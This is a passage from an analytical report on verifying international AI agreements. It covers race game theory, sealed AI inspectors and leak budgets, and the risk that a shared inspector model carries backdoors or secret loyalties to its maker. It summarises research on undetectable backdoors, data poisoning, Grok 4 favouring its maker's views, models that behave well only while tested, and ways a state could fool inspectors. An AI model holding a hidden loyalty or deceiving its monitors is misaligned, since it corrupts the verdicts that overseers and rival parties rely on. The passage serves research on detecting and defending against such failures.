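| 0.4 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 57% |
| 0.2 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.29 | 84% |
| 0.1 | 0.495 | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.27 | over 100% |

The extinction risks are the same in every row. The rows differ only in how bad the country thinks life under its rival would be, and that difference is enough to raise the threshold from slightly above 50% to a level no assurance can meet.

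With *v* at 0.4 or 0.2, the situation is a stag hunt, and a tool can solve the problem if it makes each country confident enough that the other is holding back. With *v* at 0.1, it is a prisoner's dilemma. Both countries still much prefer mutual restraint (0.495) to a mutual race (0.27), but each does slightly better by rushing even when it is certain that the other is holding back. The stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma when *v* falls below about 0.11.

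Acemoglu and Wolitzky's *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding* (2024) analyses the stag hunt when neither player knows what the other wants. A "normal" player prefers peace if the other is peaceful, and a "bad" one always attacks. If either player thinks it likely enough that the other is bad, both attack, even if both are normal. For the same reason, two governments that wanted to hold back could end up racing.

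Researchers disagree about which game the AI race resembles. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models it as a prisoner's dilemma in which a country's security is its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. The formula leaves out the possibility of a catastrophe that destroys both countries, so slowing down for safety always looks like a loss. The paper's reason is that defeat by a rival is an immediate danger while misalignment is a prospective one, and some governments may well see it that way.

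*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a race in which the cost of losing control can exceed the value of winning. Both countries pause if that cost is high enough and both race if it is low, with racing most likely when they are neck and neck. At intermediate costs, the outcome can depend on trust, as in the stag hunt, or the leader may pause while the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake. More assurance about the leader would not help in the latter case, since the laggard wants to race anyway. The disagreement is mostly about what governments value and fear, and the table shows how small a difference in values can turn one game into the other.

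A restraint tool can also change the payoffs. The thresholds in the table apply when nobody discovers cheating in time to respond. If a tool instead catches a cheat in time with probability *q*, and both countries then rush, every threshold in this example is multiplied by 1 − *q*. With *q* = 0.5, the tool lowers 57% to 28% and 84% to 42%. It also turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt with a threshold of 51%. A tool that leaks can raise the thresholds. If leaks took 0.05 off the value of mutual restraint and changed nothing else, the threshold at *v* = 0.4 would rise from 57% to 68%.

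Gan likewise finds that deterrence does not require near-certain detection. In the main example, a 32% chance of timely detection is enough to make cheating unattractive. But a rival that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. On Gan's figures, cutting the chance of successful cheating to 10% would take about six times as much monitoring, more than three times what either country would be willing to pay for. Modest monitoring that is adequate against a rival that calculates as the model assumes would be quite inadequate if the rival were reckless or valued victory more than expected.

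Engineers cannot decide on their own how much verification is adequate. In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to check a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Daley describes both numbers as political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept. The treaty the two countries signed later that year did not cover underground tests, which were the ones that would have needed inspections.

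### How the requirements multiply

Suppose, again for illustration, that a party has a 90% chance of becoming satisfied on each of the five beliefs. If these chances are independent, one party is satisfied on all five about 59% of the time (0.9⁵), and two parties are both satisfied about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). For two parties to reach 80%, each belief would need a chance of nearly 98%. This calculation also treats each government as a single decision-maker, but Daley points out that security agencies, officials and politicians whose consent is needed can use any remaining doubt to demand a stricter standard.

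These chances depend on one another. A single backdoor could hide cheating, leak secrets and favour its maker, so an examination thorough enough to rule it out would settle several doubts at once. But catching cheats conflicts with keeping secrets, so whatever satisfies a party on one makes it harder to satisfy on the other. Depending on how the five beliefs are related, the chance that one party accepts them all could be anywhere from 50% to 90%.

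One party's enthusiasm for a tool can also affect the other's trust in it. If Washington strongly favored a tool, Beijing might become suspicious of it. Evidence that one side gathers alone does little to convince the other, which can suspect its rival of choosing favorable tests or leaving out failures. A test that both sides design and watch can convince both at once. If joint testing settled three of the five beliefs for both parties together, acceptance would depend on seven separate judgments instead of ten, and its chance would rise from 35% to 48%. If it settled all five, the chance would be 59%, the same as for one party alone.

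Shared evidence still matters after the agreement starts, because tools make mistakes. Acemoglu and Wolitzky find that cooperation eventually returns when both sides see the same faulty signal, because each knows what the other believes. If only one side sees it, the other doesn't know why its rival has turned hostile, and a single error can lead to permanent conflict. Two governments that rely on separate intelligence face this risk, whereas a tool that shows both the same reading at least lets them argue about what that reading means.

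Rivals can start building shared evidence before they agree on any limits. An international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing methods later used in the verification system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Daley thinks AI would need much shorter cycles of development and testing, perhaps beginning with unofficial exercises or parallel ones in each country. Labs, chip makers and government agencies would test what each tool can detect, what information it leaks, and how quickly it gives warning.

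## AI inspectors that read secrets and report only a verdict

A human inspector who spends a week reading a rival's training code remembers it afterward. A treaty can limit what the inspector writes in the official report, but not what they tell their own government. The two sides could instead have an AI inspector read the same code and answer one agreed question, then erase the AI. If this worked, inspections could become more thorough without exposing more secrets, which would ease the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman say makes arms control rare.

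### From a jointly built bot to a single bit

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest that rival countries jointly build an "evaluations bot". Finding out what a model can do may take repeated experiments and some extra training, which require direct access to the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that a thief would need to copy the model. A government is unlikely to give its rival's staff such access, but it might give it to a bot that both sides had built and that reported only the result. Scher and Thiergart think AIs could do many kinds of sensitive work this way. They rate the idea's feasibility as medium and estimate that it would take one to four years to develop. They warn that a model capable enough for the job might not be trustworthy, and that models would have to become harder to manipulate.

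In a simpler design, one country writes a classifier, a small AI model that sorts material into categories, and the other country runs it on everything that goes into and comes out of its own AI systems. The classifier can send back only "permitted" or "not permitted", so each answer carries at most one bit, the amount of information in the result of a fair coin toss.

The classifier could miss most forbidden queries and still be useful, because a serious violation would probably take many of them. If it caught only 5% of forbidden queries and its misses were independent, a project that needed 100 such queries would escape notice about 0.6% of the time (0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.006). False alarms are harder to deal with. If the classifier wrongly flagged one query in a million, a company handling a billion queries a day would set off a thousand false alarms daily. Scher and Thiergart would send flagged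 material for closer inspection, perhaps by a multinational committee working on computers with no outside connection. The committee would then see some of the secrets that the classifier was supposed to protect.

Hiding the classifier's rules from the country running it would keep that country from tailoring its queries to get past them. But the country would then not know what the single bit meant, and a one-bit answer protects secrets only if both sides know what the classifier checks for. For example, the classifier's author could make it respond to any mention of a particular submarine while still returning only one bit.

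Nuclear arms control has a precedent for this kind of inspection. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* describes CIVET, a system that analyses radiation readings from nuclear warheads. It runs jointly developed software on simple hardware and shows inspectors only whether the warhead passed. Simple hardware is enough for this narrow task, but deciding whether a large body of code complies with an agreement takes something closer to a human reader.

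### A model as the trusted third party

Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible*, argue that an AI model could be the third party to which both sides entrust their secrets. They call the arrangement a Trusted Capable Model Environment and introduce it with a classic problem from cryptography. Two millionaires want to know who is richer, but neither wants to disclose their wealth. They first agree on four things:

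- the model, such as Google's open model Gemma
- the prompt, which tells the model to say "first" if the first number is bigger and "second" otherwise
- the permitted inputs, which are two 32-bit whole numbers
- the permitted outputs, which are the words "first" and "second"

Each millionaire then enters a number, and the environment releases only the one-word answer.

An ordinary program could do the same, so a model is worth using only when nobody can reduce the question to arithmetic. In another of the paper's examples, a regulator wants to know whether a business stores its customers' data insecurely, and the business wants to keep its code private. They agree on a model and a prompt. The model reads the code and the database, and can answer only YES or NO. An AI agreement could use the same method to check whether a developer's code contains a forbidden training method.

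The environment must meet three requirements. It must be stateless, meaning that the model keeps nothing between uses, so it cannot leak one party's data later. It must put fixed limits on what information goes in and out, and let both parties confirm that the agreed model and prompt are running. And the model must be trustworthy and good enough at the task. Shumailov and colleagues imagine a model built permanently into hardware. The parties could X-ray the hardware to check it against the blueprints, put it in a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals, allow it to answer only with a number from 1 to 10, and switch off the power to clear its memory.

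Cryptography already offers ways to do without a trusted third party, including zero-knowledge proofs and secure multi-party computation, which lets several parties calculate a joint result without showing one another their private data. Both have strong mathematical guarantees, but someone must first write the question as a precise calculation, and larger calculations need more computing. Cryptography is the better choice for finding out which of two millionaires is richer, but nobody knows how to write the calculation for a question such as "does this code hide a prohibited experiment?" If an AI model attempts an answer, the parties are relying on its judgement and on the security of the environment it runs in.

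Shumailov and colleagues also tested Gemini 1.5 Flash, a lightweight model from 2024, on a task with a precise answer. They gave it a thousand random networks of coloured points and asked whether each colouring was valid, meaning that no two connected points had the same colour. The model was right only 35% of the time. Of the colourings it approved, 83% were valid, but it approved only 14% of all the valid ones. An inspector with that record would accuse about six of every seven compliant projects. Current models are far more capable, and even the older ones were more often able to write a correct program for checking the colours. An AI inspector should therefore use ordinary software for precise questions and its own judgement for the rest.

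The paper describes several limits of the approach. Human language is too imprecise for anyone to prove that a model answered the question the parties meant. There is no settled view on who should run the environment. The sealed modes of the AI chips available at the time did not ensure that everything a model had read was erased, so operators might have to cut the power between uses. Information could also leak through side channels, such as the time a computation takes or the power it draws. Rivals might not trust the sealed hardware either.

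Engineers have since built working systems. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) presents one that runs generative models inside trusted execution environments, on text and other kinds of data from several parties. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) reported in August 2026 on a test of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite that used a similar sealed environment. The test kept the model's weights secret from AVERI and AVERI's test questions secret from Google. Both could approve the code before any encrypted material entered the environment, and only AVERI decrypted and graded the answers. The test shows that two organisations can keep secrets from each other during an evaluation when both want it to work, but the environment belonged to Google and neither side was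 trying to break in.

### Agentic Witnessing, step by step

*Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) gives a detailed design for an inspector that reads a whole collection of files. The prover owns the files, and the verifier wants to know something about them. The auditor is a language model that can search and read the files, and it runs inside a trusted execution environment. The verifier also uses a language model, to break a broad question, such as whether some code does what a paper describes, into narrower true-or-false questions for the auditor.

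An audit has seven steps:

1. The prover signs a ticket that limits the audit, for example to 40 questions, with at most 50 requests to the prover's files for each.
2. The prover starts the auditor, whose source code is public. The processor signs a statement identifying the program, and both sides check it.
3. The prover makes a hash of every file and a hash of the complete list, then signs them and sends them to the auditor. This commits the prover to its files before the questions start.
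4. The verifier asks a question, and the auditor looks through the files for the answer. If a file does not match its hash, the auditor stops the audit.
5. The auditor answers "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". A fixed filter blocks anything else.
6. The prover signs a record of what the auditor read and concluded. The verifier then receives a signed certificate of the answer, with no explanation.
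7. After the last question, the auditor writes a full log that includes its reasoning, encrypts it so that only the prover can read it, and keeps no memory of the audit.

A chain of hashes protects the record. The first hash combines the hash of the file list with the ticket. Each later one combines the previous hash with the auditor's latest request and the prover's response:

Hᵢ = hash(Hᵢ₋₁, request, response)

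If anyone altered an early entry, every later hash would change. In a dispute, the prover could decrypt the log and show exactly what the auditor had read.

A small open language model can run inside the sealed hardware, where nobody else sees the files. A stronger model can run on an outside company's servers, but that company then receives parts of the files. Rowstron calls this a significant compromise and expects it to become unnecessary once AI companies offer their best models in sealed environments. Sharing parts of the files this way would probably be unacceptable to the United States and China, since the companies with the strongest models belong to one side or the other.

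### How much forty answers can reveal

The auditor's short answers limit how much the verifier can learn. If there are A possible answers and the verifier can ask K questions, the answers carry at most K × log₂ A bits. With four possible answers and 40 questions, for example, the limit is 40 × 2 = 80 bits. This limit holds even if the verifier tricks the auditor, as long as the filter and the question counter work and nothing leaks by another route.

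At 80 bits a session, copying a model with a trillion 16-bit weights would take 200 billion sessions.

A cryptographic key is much smaller, often just 256 bits, and Rowstron points out that a verifier could ask about a key one bit at a time. One session cannot reveal the whole key, but four could, since together they can reveal up to 320 bits. Three might be enough, because 240 known bits would leave only 65,536 (2¹⁶) possible keys to try. These figures assume that the verifier can make full use of all four possible answers to each question. True-or-false questions yield at most one bit each, so the key would take seven sessions, or less than two months of weekly inspections.

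A limit on each session therefore isn't enough, and the parties would need one for the whole life of the agreement. The prover can also keep keys out of the files it submits. Rowstron suggests that the prover could approve each question before the auditor sees it, but the prover could then also block awkward questions about compliance.

The number of bits is also a poor measure of how much a leak matters. Whether a data centre does military work is a one-bit secret. The month in which a rival expects to finish a project takes less than five bits if it could be any month in the next two years. One session could leak more than a dozen facts of that size.

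The time an answer takes can also carry information. If the verifier could tell apart 1,000 delays, each delay could add about 10 bits, five times as much as the answer itself. Rowstron suggests making every response take the same time, perhaps 20 minutes, but did not implement this. At 20 minutes each, forty questions would take more than 13 hours. Cankaya adds that a malicious device can leak a bit by failing on purpose, and proposes that the parties agree on how many faults they will tolerate before investigating.

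Tighter limits protect the prover but let the verifier ask fewer questions about compliance. In Rowstron's experiments, checking five properties of a codebase took 23 to 54 questions, and seven of the 21 audits needed more than 40. An AI agreement would probably cover more properties and far more code.

### Tests on published code

Those experiments used 21 computer science papers whose authors had published their code. For each paper, the verifier checked whether the code implemented the system in the paper and whether there was good evidence that it had produced the paper's results. It also checked whether the code was complete and tested, whether it had the quality of a prototype or a finished product, and whether it implemented cryptography correctly.

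The answer to the first two questions should almost always have been yes. Of the 42 answers, 37 were yes, and Rowstron checked the other five and thought they seemed correct. As a control, the experiment then paired each codebase with a paper chosen at random from the other 20, and all 42 answers were no, as they should have been. The auditor could tell matching code from code for a different paper, but a cheat would try to make the difference much subtler.

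A harder test happened by accident. Rowstron had the system audit its own code against a draft of the paper. The draft described limits on the number of questions that nobody had programmed yet, and the audit found that they were missing.

The auditor was less reliable on the three questions about quality. These concerned only the code, so the answers should not have changed when it was paired with the wrong paper, but 18 of the 63 (29%) did. Rowstron describes the changed answers as borderline cases. An agreement would also have borderline cases, and a verdict that can change when the inspection is repeated is weak grounds for accusing another country.

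A second control gave Gemini CLI, Google's coding tool, full access to the code and the papers. Its results differed from 11 of the auditor's 105 answers, all of them about quality. In one case, it found no trace of the insecure, custom-made cryptography that the audit had reported. In another, the audit had called a codebase complete although the source files were empty shells. The auditor had answered earlier in the same audit that this code did not implement the paper's system, but it carries nothing over from one question to the next. This restriction protects the prover's secrets, but here it made the audit less accurate.

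The other 94 answers matched but could still be wrong, because Gemini CLI and the auditor both relied on Google's Gemini models and may make the same mistakes. Rowstron also did not check every statement by hand. The experiment only imitated the sealed hardware, and it sent the code to a model on Google's servers, which was harmless because the code was already public.

### What a hostile state could do

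The researchers whose code the auditor read were not trying to fool it. The simplest of several ways a state could try would be to show the auditor a clean copy of its files and run something else. The hashes prove that the files stayed the same during the audit, but not that the state uses them. To rule out this kind of cheating, the inspection has to connect the files to what the chips are doing. Cankaya's design does this by recording hashes of a data centre's network traffic as it happens. The verifier can later pick some of those hashes at random and demand that the prover submit the matching data to a secure inspection system inside its own facility.

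The inspected material could also mislead the inspector. A language model takes instructions as text, so it may mistake text in a file for an instruction. Rowstron considers it infeasible to keep such text from an auditor that must read everything, and relies on the record instead. A prover that plants misleading text has committed to it in advance and signed for it afterwards, so proof of the attempt survives even if the trick works.

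This would worry a company whose regulator can go to court. But the prover holds the only key to the full log, and no court can make the United States or China hand it over. A treaty could require each side to open its logs in a dispute, but that would reveal much more than 80 bits. The record also doesn't protect against a backdoor in the inspector.

Time may help the verifier more. In Cankaya's design, the prover has to store the recorded data or be able to reproduce it, so newer software can re-examine old records, which isn't possible with a human inspector's visit. A cheater would have to fool today's AI inspector and also guess what future ones will be able to detect.

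Forethought's sketch of confidential monitoring is meant to counter deception by having the inspector report more than a verdict. Two organisations would jointly hire an AI auditor and agree on its questions. The auditor would read one organisation's data, ask for anything that seemed missing, and give both organisations its conclusions, along with how confident it was that it had seen everything relevant and that nobody had tried to distort its findings. The auditor's operators would then delete the data. The confidence assessment could alert a verifier to a staged inspection, but it would also leak more information than a verdict alone. Forethought thinks the most useful versions would need very high reliability, and suggests starting with legal and financial audits. It also proposes building prototypes that try to tell a real environment from a counterfeit one.

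### Inspecting computing workloads

An inspector may not need to read code to answer some questions. Hausenloy and Li built one on Anthropic's Claude that, as Cankaya describes, examines records of chips' power, utilisation, memory, clock speeds and temperature. In a demonstration, the inspector used these measurements to judge whether the chips were training a model or running a finished one, and how large the model was. Those distinctions are useful for an agreement that restricts large training runs but allows companies to keep serving their customers.

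This inspector returns a verdict, a level of confidence and the signals that support the verdict. Reasons make a verdict easier to check, but they use up the leak budget. Suppose the confidence is a whole percentage and the inspector can cite any combination of the five kinds of measurement. Each report could then reveal nearly 13 bits: up to about 6.7 from the confidence, 5 from the citations and 1 from a yes-or-no verdict. Seven reports would exceed the 80 bits that Agentic Witnessing allows for 40 answers.

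*Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?* offers some evidence that such measurements contain the necessary information. Its verifier was built using only power readings from the training of Meta's Llama models. It recognised training runs of Alibaba's Qwen models as similar, and separated them from the training of an image classifier and from models answering queries. BERT, an older kind of language model, was closer to the boundary.

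A state that wanted to hide a training run could try to make the run's power use look like that of another kind of workload. Scher and Thiergart expect that a verifier would find it difficult to classify such a state's workloads from power consumption alone. They think it might become feasible if the verifier had temporary access to the code, which would provide correctly labelled examples to learn from.

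Many rules would need an inspector that understands what a system is doing. Cankaya's examples are rules about what people use a model for, what data it was trained on, and whether it reasons in text that humans can read. Whether inspectors will improve as fast as the systems they inspect is an open question.

### Finding out whether a deal exists

Rivals could also use a sealed AI before they have an agreement to verify. Suppose one country would accept a pause in AI development of at most 12 months, and another thinks a pause is worthwhile only if it lasts at least 6 months. A deal is possible, but neither wants to reveal its limit first, because the other could use it to bargain harder. Each could tell its limit to an AI mediator in confidence. The mediator would announce only "deal possible" or "no deal", and the operators would then erase the mediator.

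Cryptography could compare two numbers without AI. A language model would help if the positions included conditions in ordinary language, such as an exemption for safety research or a demand for inspections at particular sites. It might also find a trade that neither government had considered.

Even a single answer reveals something. If a country that wants a pause of at least 6 months hears "no deal", it learns that its rival would accept only a shorter one. With repeated attempts, it could learn the rival's limit almost exactly. If that limit could be anywhere from 0 to 32 months, each well-chosen offer would halve the range, and five would narrow it to a single month. The parties would therefore have to limit the number of attempts, as they would limit an inspector's questions.

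A mediator also can't assume that both sides are honest with it. If it proposes the midpoint between their limits, honest reports lead to a pause of 9 months. The country that would accept 12 could claim a limit of 8 and bring the proposal down to 7, but if it claimed 5, it would lose the deal. Bargaining theory shows that, without an outside subsidy, a mediator generally can't both remove this temptation and find every worthwhile deal. An AI mediator could still find agreements that governments would otherwise miss for fear of stating their positions.

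*Conditional Recall* (2025) examines how AIs could negotiate and disclose secrets inside trusted execution environments. In *Security awareness in LLM agents* (2026), AI agents negotiate over a secret invention. Some learn that outsiders may see their messages. Others read a statement that they are inside a trusted execution environment, which will erase the conversation if there is no deal. In another version, the agent can also use a tool that checks the environment's certificate. Anyone can write a reassuring statement, so a government would want its agent to check the certificate before revealing the government's real negotiating limit. The check would reassure the government only to the extent that it trusts the hardware behind it.

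## How a shared model could secretly favour its maker

A trusted execution environment can prove which model it is running, but not whether that model secretly favours its maker. Shumailov and colleagues assume that somebody has already vetted the model and found no known backdoors, but for rival states, that vetting is a large part of the problem.

### Two fears about one model

Rivals can accept a restraint tool on the basis of checks rather than trust in anyone's motives. An AI inspector makes that trust necessary again, because its verdict matters most where nobody else is allowed to see the evidence. Everyone who relies on the inspector has to worry that it has goals of its own, and the maker's rival also has to worry that it secretly favours its maker.

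*A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* defines a secret loyalty as one in which someone has intentionally caused a model to advance the interests of a particular actor, its principal, without telling the people who use or audit the model. Scheming, by contrast, could arise without anyone wanting it. Secret loyalties can range from taking one fixed action in response to one signal to looking for chances to help the principal in every conversation, with the model choosing its own methods.

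Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, judged that models did not yet have the awareness and agency for the broad kind, but might soon. They considered simple backdoors already feasible. A simple backdoor would be enough to corrupt an inspector, because the job is so narrow that the inspector would only have to answer "compliant" when it read its maker's forbidden code. Limits on an inspector's output stop a disloyal one from leaking much, but they don't prevent a false verdict, which takes only one bit.

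A model can also favour its maker without anyone having planned it. In July 2025, users found that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, consulted Musk's stated views before answering some political questions. According to *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, xAI called this unintended and attributed it to the model's knowledge of its own origins. A shared model used as an inspector might favour its maker for the same reason, and the maker could truthfully deny having arranged it.

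Even an honest maker cannot be sure that its model has no hidden loyalty to someone else. Banerjee and Aarne report that in 2025 a security researcher, working alone, got a backdoor into the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 through its public training data. A foreign intelligence service could try the same with far more resources. Hidden loyalties are also a danger for an alignment handoff. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* describes scenarios in which secretly loyal AIs automate AI research and tamper with training so that their successors share the loyalty. A developer therefore has to rule out hidden loyalties before a handoff, but it can examine its own staff, data and training records, which a rival usually cannot do.

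### What testing cannot rule out

Suppose a bank hires a company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The model does well in all the bank's tests, but the company has kept a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing the application slightly. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that some backdoors of this kind escape every efficient test, meaning every test whose running time doesn't grow explosively with the size of the model. Like the loan model, an inspector that can answer only "compliant" or "violation" sorts each case into one of two categories.

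The paper has two main results, which differ in what the tester can see. In the black-box version, the tester can only query the model. If secure digital signatures exist, a malicious maker can backdoor any such model so that nobody without the key can feasibly find even one input on which it differs from the honest version. In the white-box version, the tester also has the weights and the training data. That proof covers only two simple kinds of model and assumes that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve, including a group that also underlies encryption designed to withstand quantum computers.

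*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extended the white-box result to a class of deep networks. Even a tester with unlimited computing power could hardly tell a network with a backdoor from one without, because the two are statistically almost the same. The result requires several conditions that ordinary language models do not meet, such as a fixed random first layer. Earlier work covers some language models, but Bogdanov and colleagues call its methods far from practical.

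These theorems show that passing every available test cannot, in general, prove that a model has no backdoor, though they do not establish that any existing language model contains an undetectable one.

Backdoors that enter through training data seem easier to counter. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considered attackers who can influence a model only through the labels on its training examples. If training can teach the model when to misbehave, the same training can teach a defender's model to recognise those occasions. The defender needs the weights and as many labelled examples of the trigger as the attacker used. In experiments on four language models, Kaneko found no backdoor that both worked and resisted reconstruction.

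A defender may have no examples of the trigger, though, and Kaneko's result doesn't help find them. The result also doesn't cover a maker that controls the rest of the training process or edits the weights directly. It is therefore more reassuring about outsiders who contaminate a model's data than about the maker, whom a rival has most reason to suspect.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) showed in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that users can sometimes neutralise a backdoor without finding it. Suppose a model should multiply numbers by three, but a backdoor may make it give a wrong answer for 17. A user can pick a random number, such as 58, and add it to 17 to get 75. The user then asks the model to triple 75 and 58, and subtracts the second answer from the first. This gives 225 − 174 = 51, the right answer for 17, without asking the model about 17. The method works because the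 correct answer for 17 can be computed from the correct answers for other numbers. Whether some code hides a prohibited experiment probably can't be worked out in this way from answers about other code.

### Audits for secret loyalties

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, tested how well auditors can find a secret loyalty. They trained small language models to encourage extreme acts that would benefit a particular politician, but only under narrow conditions. The loyalty appeared in about 70% of the conversations that met those conditions. They then tried five ways of drawing it out through conversation, making 30 attempts with each method on each model.

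No attempt succeeded when the auditor did not know which politician the model favoured, even if the auditor knew the conditions that triggered the behaviour. When the auditor knew the politician but not the conditions, the best method succeeded in 17% of attempts on one model. In models trained on data with a smaller share of loyal examples, no method succeeded in more than about 3% of attempts. An automated auditing agent could not reliably tell loyal models from ordinary ones unless it knew both the politician and the conditions.

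These rates are for single attempts, so an auditor who suspects the right politician could do much better by trying repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 17% chance of success, 30 attempts would all fail only about 0.4% of the time (0.83³⁰). Real attempts are not independent, and the auditor has to recognise a success, but knowing whom to suspect clearly helps. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* similarly argues that a specific beneficiary gives defenders something to look for.

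Rival states already suspect each other, which narrows the search for a secret loyalty. Lamerton and Roger suggest that an auditor could test every possible principal (whoever the model might secretly serve) with every possible condition (whatever might trigger that loyalty). With 100 principals, 1,000 conditions and 20 conversations for each pair, that would take two million conversations. If the only suspect is the maker's government, it takes 20,000. The auditor could also have a model that serves as an inspector review the same code twice, once under an American company's name and once under a Chinese company's, and compare the verdicts. But the real condition might not be on the list, and a model that recognises the test might behave well until it is over.

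Looking at the training data worked better. An AI monitor read 100 random samples from each dataset and rated how concerning they were. When one-eighth of the data was loyal material, five of the seven samples with the highest rating came from it. When about 3% was, one of the three highest-rated samples did. These are small numbers, but even one such sample would give an auditor a reason to investigate. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* warns that innocuous-looking data can also transmit traits, so finding nothing suspicious in the data wouldn't prove that a model has no secret loyalty either.

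Lamerton and Roger did not test methods that examine a model's internal workings. In earlier work they summarise, such methods uncovered some hidden objectives, while direct questioning under realistic conditions never did. They also cite a finding that backdoors can survive safety training, and that training a model not to misbehave can hide a backdoor instead of removing it. A well-funded state could probably make a loyalty harder to find than the ones in their experiment, and could test it in advance against every published audit.

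### Publishing the weights

If the maker publishes the inspector's weights, every party can run its own audits, including audits of the model's internals. Each can also confirm that the published model is the one in the sealed environment. Shumailov and colleagues note that fully confirming this is impractical, perhaps impossible, when the model is secret. Publishing the weights would remove some suspicions, but not the fear of a backdoor that no test can find.

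Having the weights would also let a state practise cheating. Shumailov and colleagues warn that an adversary with an open model can efficiently search offline for inputs that fool it. Suppose one in 10,000 versions of a forbidden file gets past the inspector. A state that could test its files only in official sessions of 40 questions would need about 250 sessions, on average, to find one, and each failure could expose it. With the weights, it could run all 10,000 tests in private and submit only the file that worked.

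The parties could keep the model's weights secret until an inspection starts, but then nobody could audit the model beforehand. They could instead publish several inspector models and draw one at random after the prover has committed to its files. A cheating prover would have to fool all of them to be sure of passing, but the parties would have several models to vet.

### Building the inspector together

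Scher and Thiergart think joint design could give both countries confidence that their evaluations bot has no backdoor. For that to work, the countries would have to share control of everything that shapes the model: the training program, the data, the computers and the random numbers.

The random numbers matter because, in the white-box backdoors that Goldwasser and colleagues described in 2022, the maker leaves the training program and data intact and tampers only with the randomness. One remedy they discuss is a coin-flipping protocol. Each side picks a number and sends the other a commitment to it, then both reveal their numbers and add them, keeping only a fixed number of final digits. Neither can change its number after seeing the other's, so the result is random if at least one side chose at random. A side could force another round by refusing to reveal its number, so the rules would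 have to penalise refusals.

Agreeing on data takes more work. Each side could remove material it distrusts, but Banerjee and Aarne cite research in which about 250 malicious documents were enough to backdoor models of various sizes. A reviewer would have to find those among many millions of others. The two sides could instead train an existing model together for its new job, which would be much cheaper, but any backdoor in the original might survive.

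The countries also need to know how to train a good inspector. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that checking a computation is far easier than checking the expertise of whoever designed it. If American engineers propose an unusual training method, Chinese engineers must either understand it well enough to rule out a trick or insist on a simpler one. The Americans may also prefer the simpler method, because explaining their best ones would reveal valuable secrets. A jointly built inspector could therefore be noticeably worse than the best models on either side.

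A country that has already trained a model can try to prove how it did so. This country, the developer, keeps a transcript of the training that includes saved copies of the model, and the other country re-runs parts of it to check whether each saved copy leads to the next. Suppose the other country re-runs 100 of the transcript's 10,000 segments, chosen at random. If the developer falsified 100 segments, the chance of re-running at least one of them is about 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63). If it falsified only one, the chance is 1%. A small sample is therefore weak protection against a simple backdoor, which can take very little training to install. Re-running everything would take about as much computation as training the model again.

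A re-run also has to match the original exactly, or the two sides will argue about whether a difference is innocent. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, which contains Cankaya's design, proposes recording the type of chip, the software versions, how the chips divided the work and how many examples they processed at once. The re-run needs a computer that both sides trust not to leak the developer's data or report a false match, and rivals may not have one.

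Even a perfect match between the re-run and the original model shows only that the transcript is accurate. If the developer tampered with the random numbers but recorded them accurately, the re-run would reproduce the backdoored model exactly. The countries would therefore need to generate the random numbers together before training began, which rules out this proof for most existing models.

### Two inspectors that must agree

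Each side could bring its own model instead of trusting a shared one. In Cankaya's design, the prover, the verifier and a third party each have a separate computer inside the prover's data centre. All three computers receive the same material, and a verdict leaves the data centre only if they agree. Each side needs to trust only its own equipment.

| What the prover did | Verifier's inspector | Prover's inspector | Result |
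| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Complied | Compliant | Compliant | "Compliant" |
| Complied | Violation, by mistake or on purpose | Compliant | Deadlock |
| Cheated | Violation | Violation | "Violation" |
| Cheated | Violation | Compliant, by mistake or on purpose | Deadlock |
| Cheated | Compliant, because the prover fooled it | Compliant | "Compliant" |

A disloyal inspector can't produce a false verdict alone, because the other inspector can block it. But a cheating prover controls one of the two inspectors, so it only has to fool the verifier's. The prover's inspector therefore adds little to the chance of catching the prover. Its purpose is to stop the verifier's inspector from leaking secrets or making a false accusation.

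A deadlock can occur because the verifier invents a violation and an honest prover disputes it, or because a cheating prover blocks a true finding. Who gains depends on the agreement's rule for deadlocks. If a deadlock counts as compliance, a cheating prover can block every accusation, but if it counts as a violation, a hostile verifier can convict an innocent prover whenever it likes. Under Cankaya's design, a deadlock releases nothing and starts an investigation, which gives a cheating prover more time and gives the verifier a pretext to see more of its rival's secrets.

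The verifier can also learn from a deadlock, as long as honest inspectors rarely disagree. Suppose the verifier thinks there is a 5% chance that the prover is cheating. Suppose also that the verifier's inspector would catch 80% of violations and that a cheating prover would always block the finding. If honest inspectors disagree about an innocent prover 10% of the time, a deadlock raises the probability of cheating from 5% to about 30%. If they disagree only 1% of the time, the probability rises to 81%. If they disagree 29% of the time, the rate at which answers about code quality changed in Rowstron's experiment, it rises to just 13%. Paired inspectors therefore work best on narrow questions with clear answers. Outsiders learn less from a deadlock than the verifier does, because they can't be sure that the verifier's inspector was honest.

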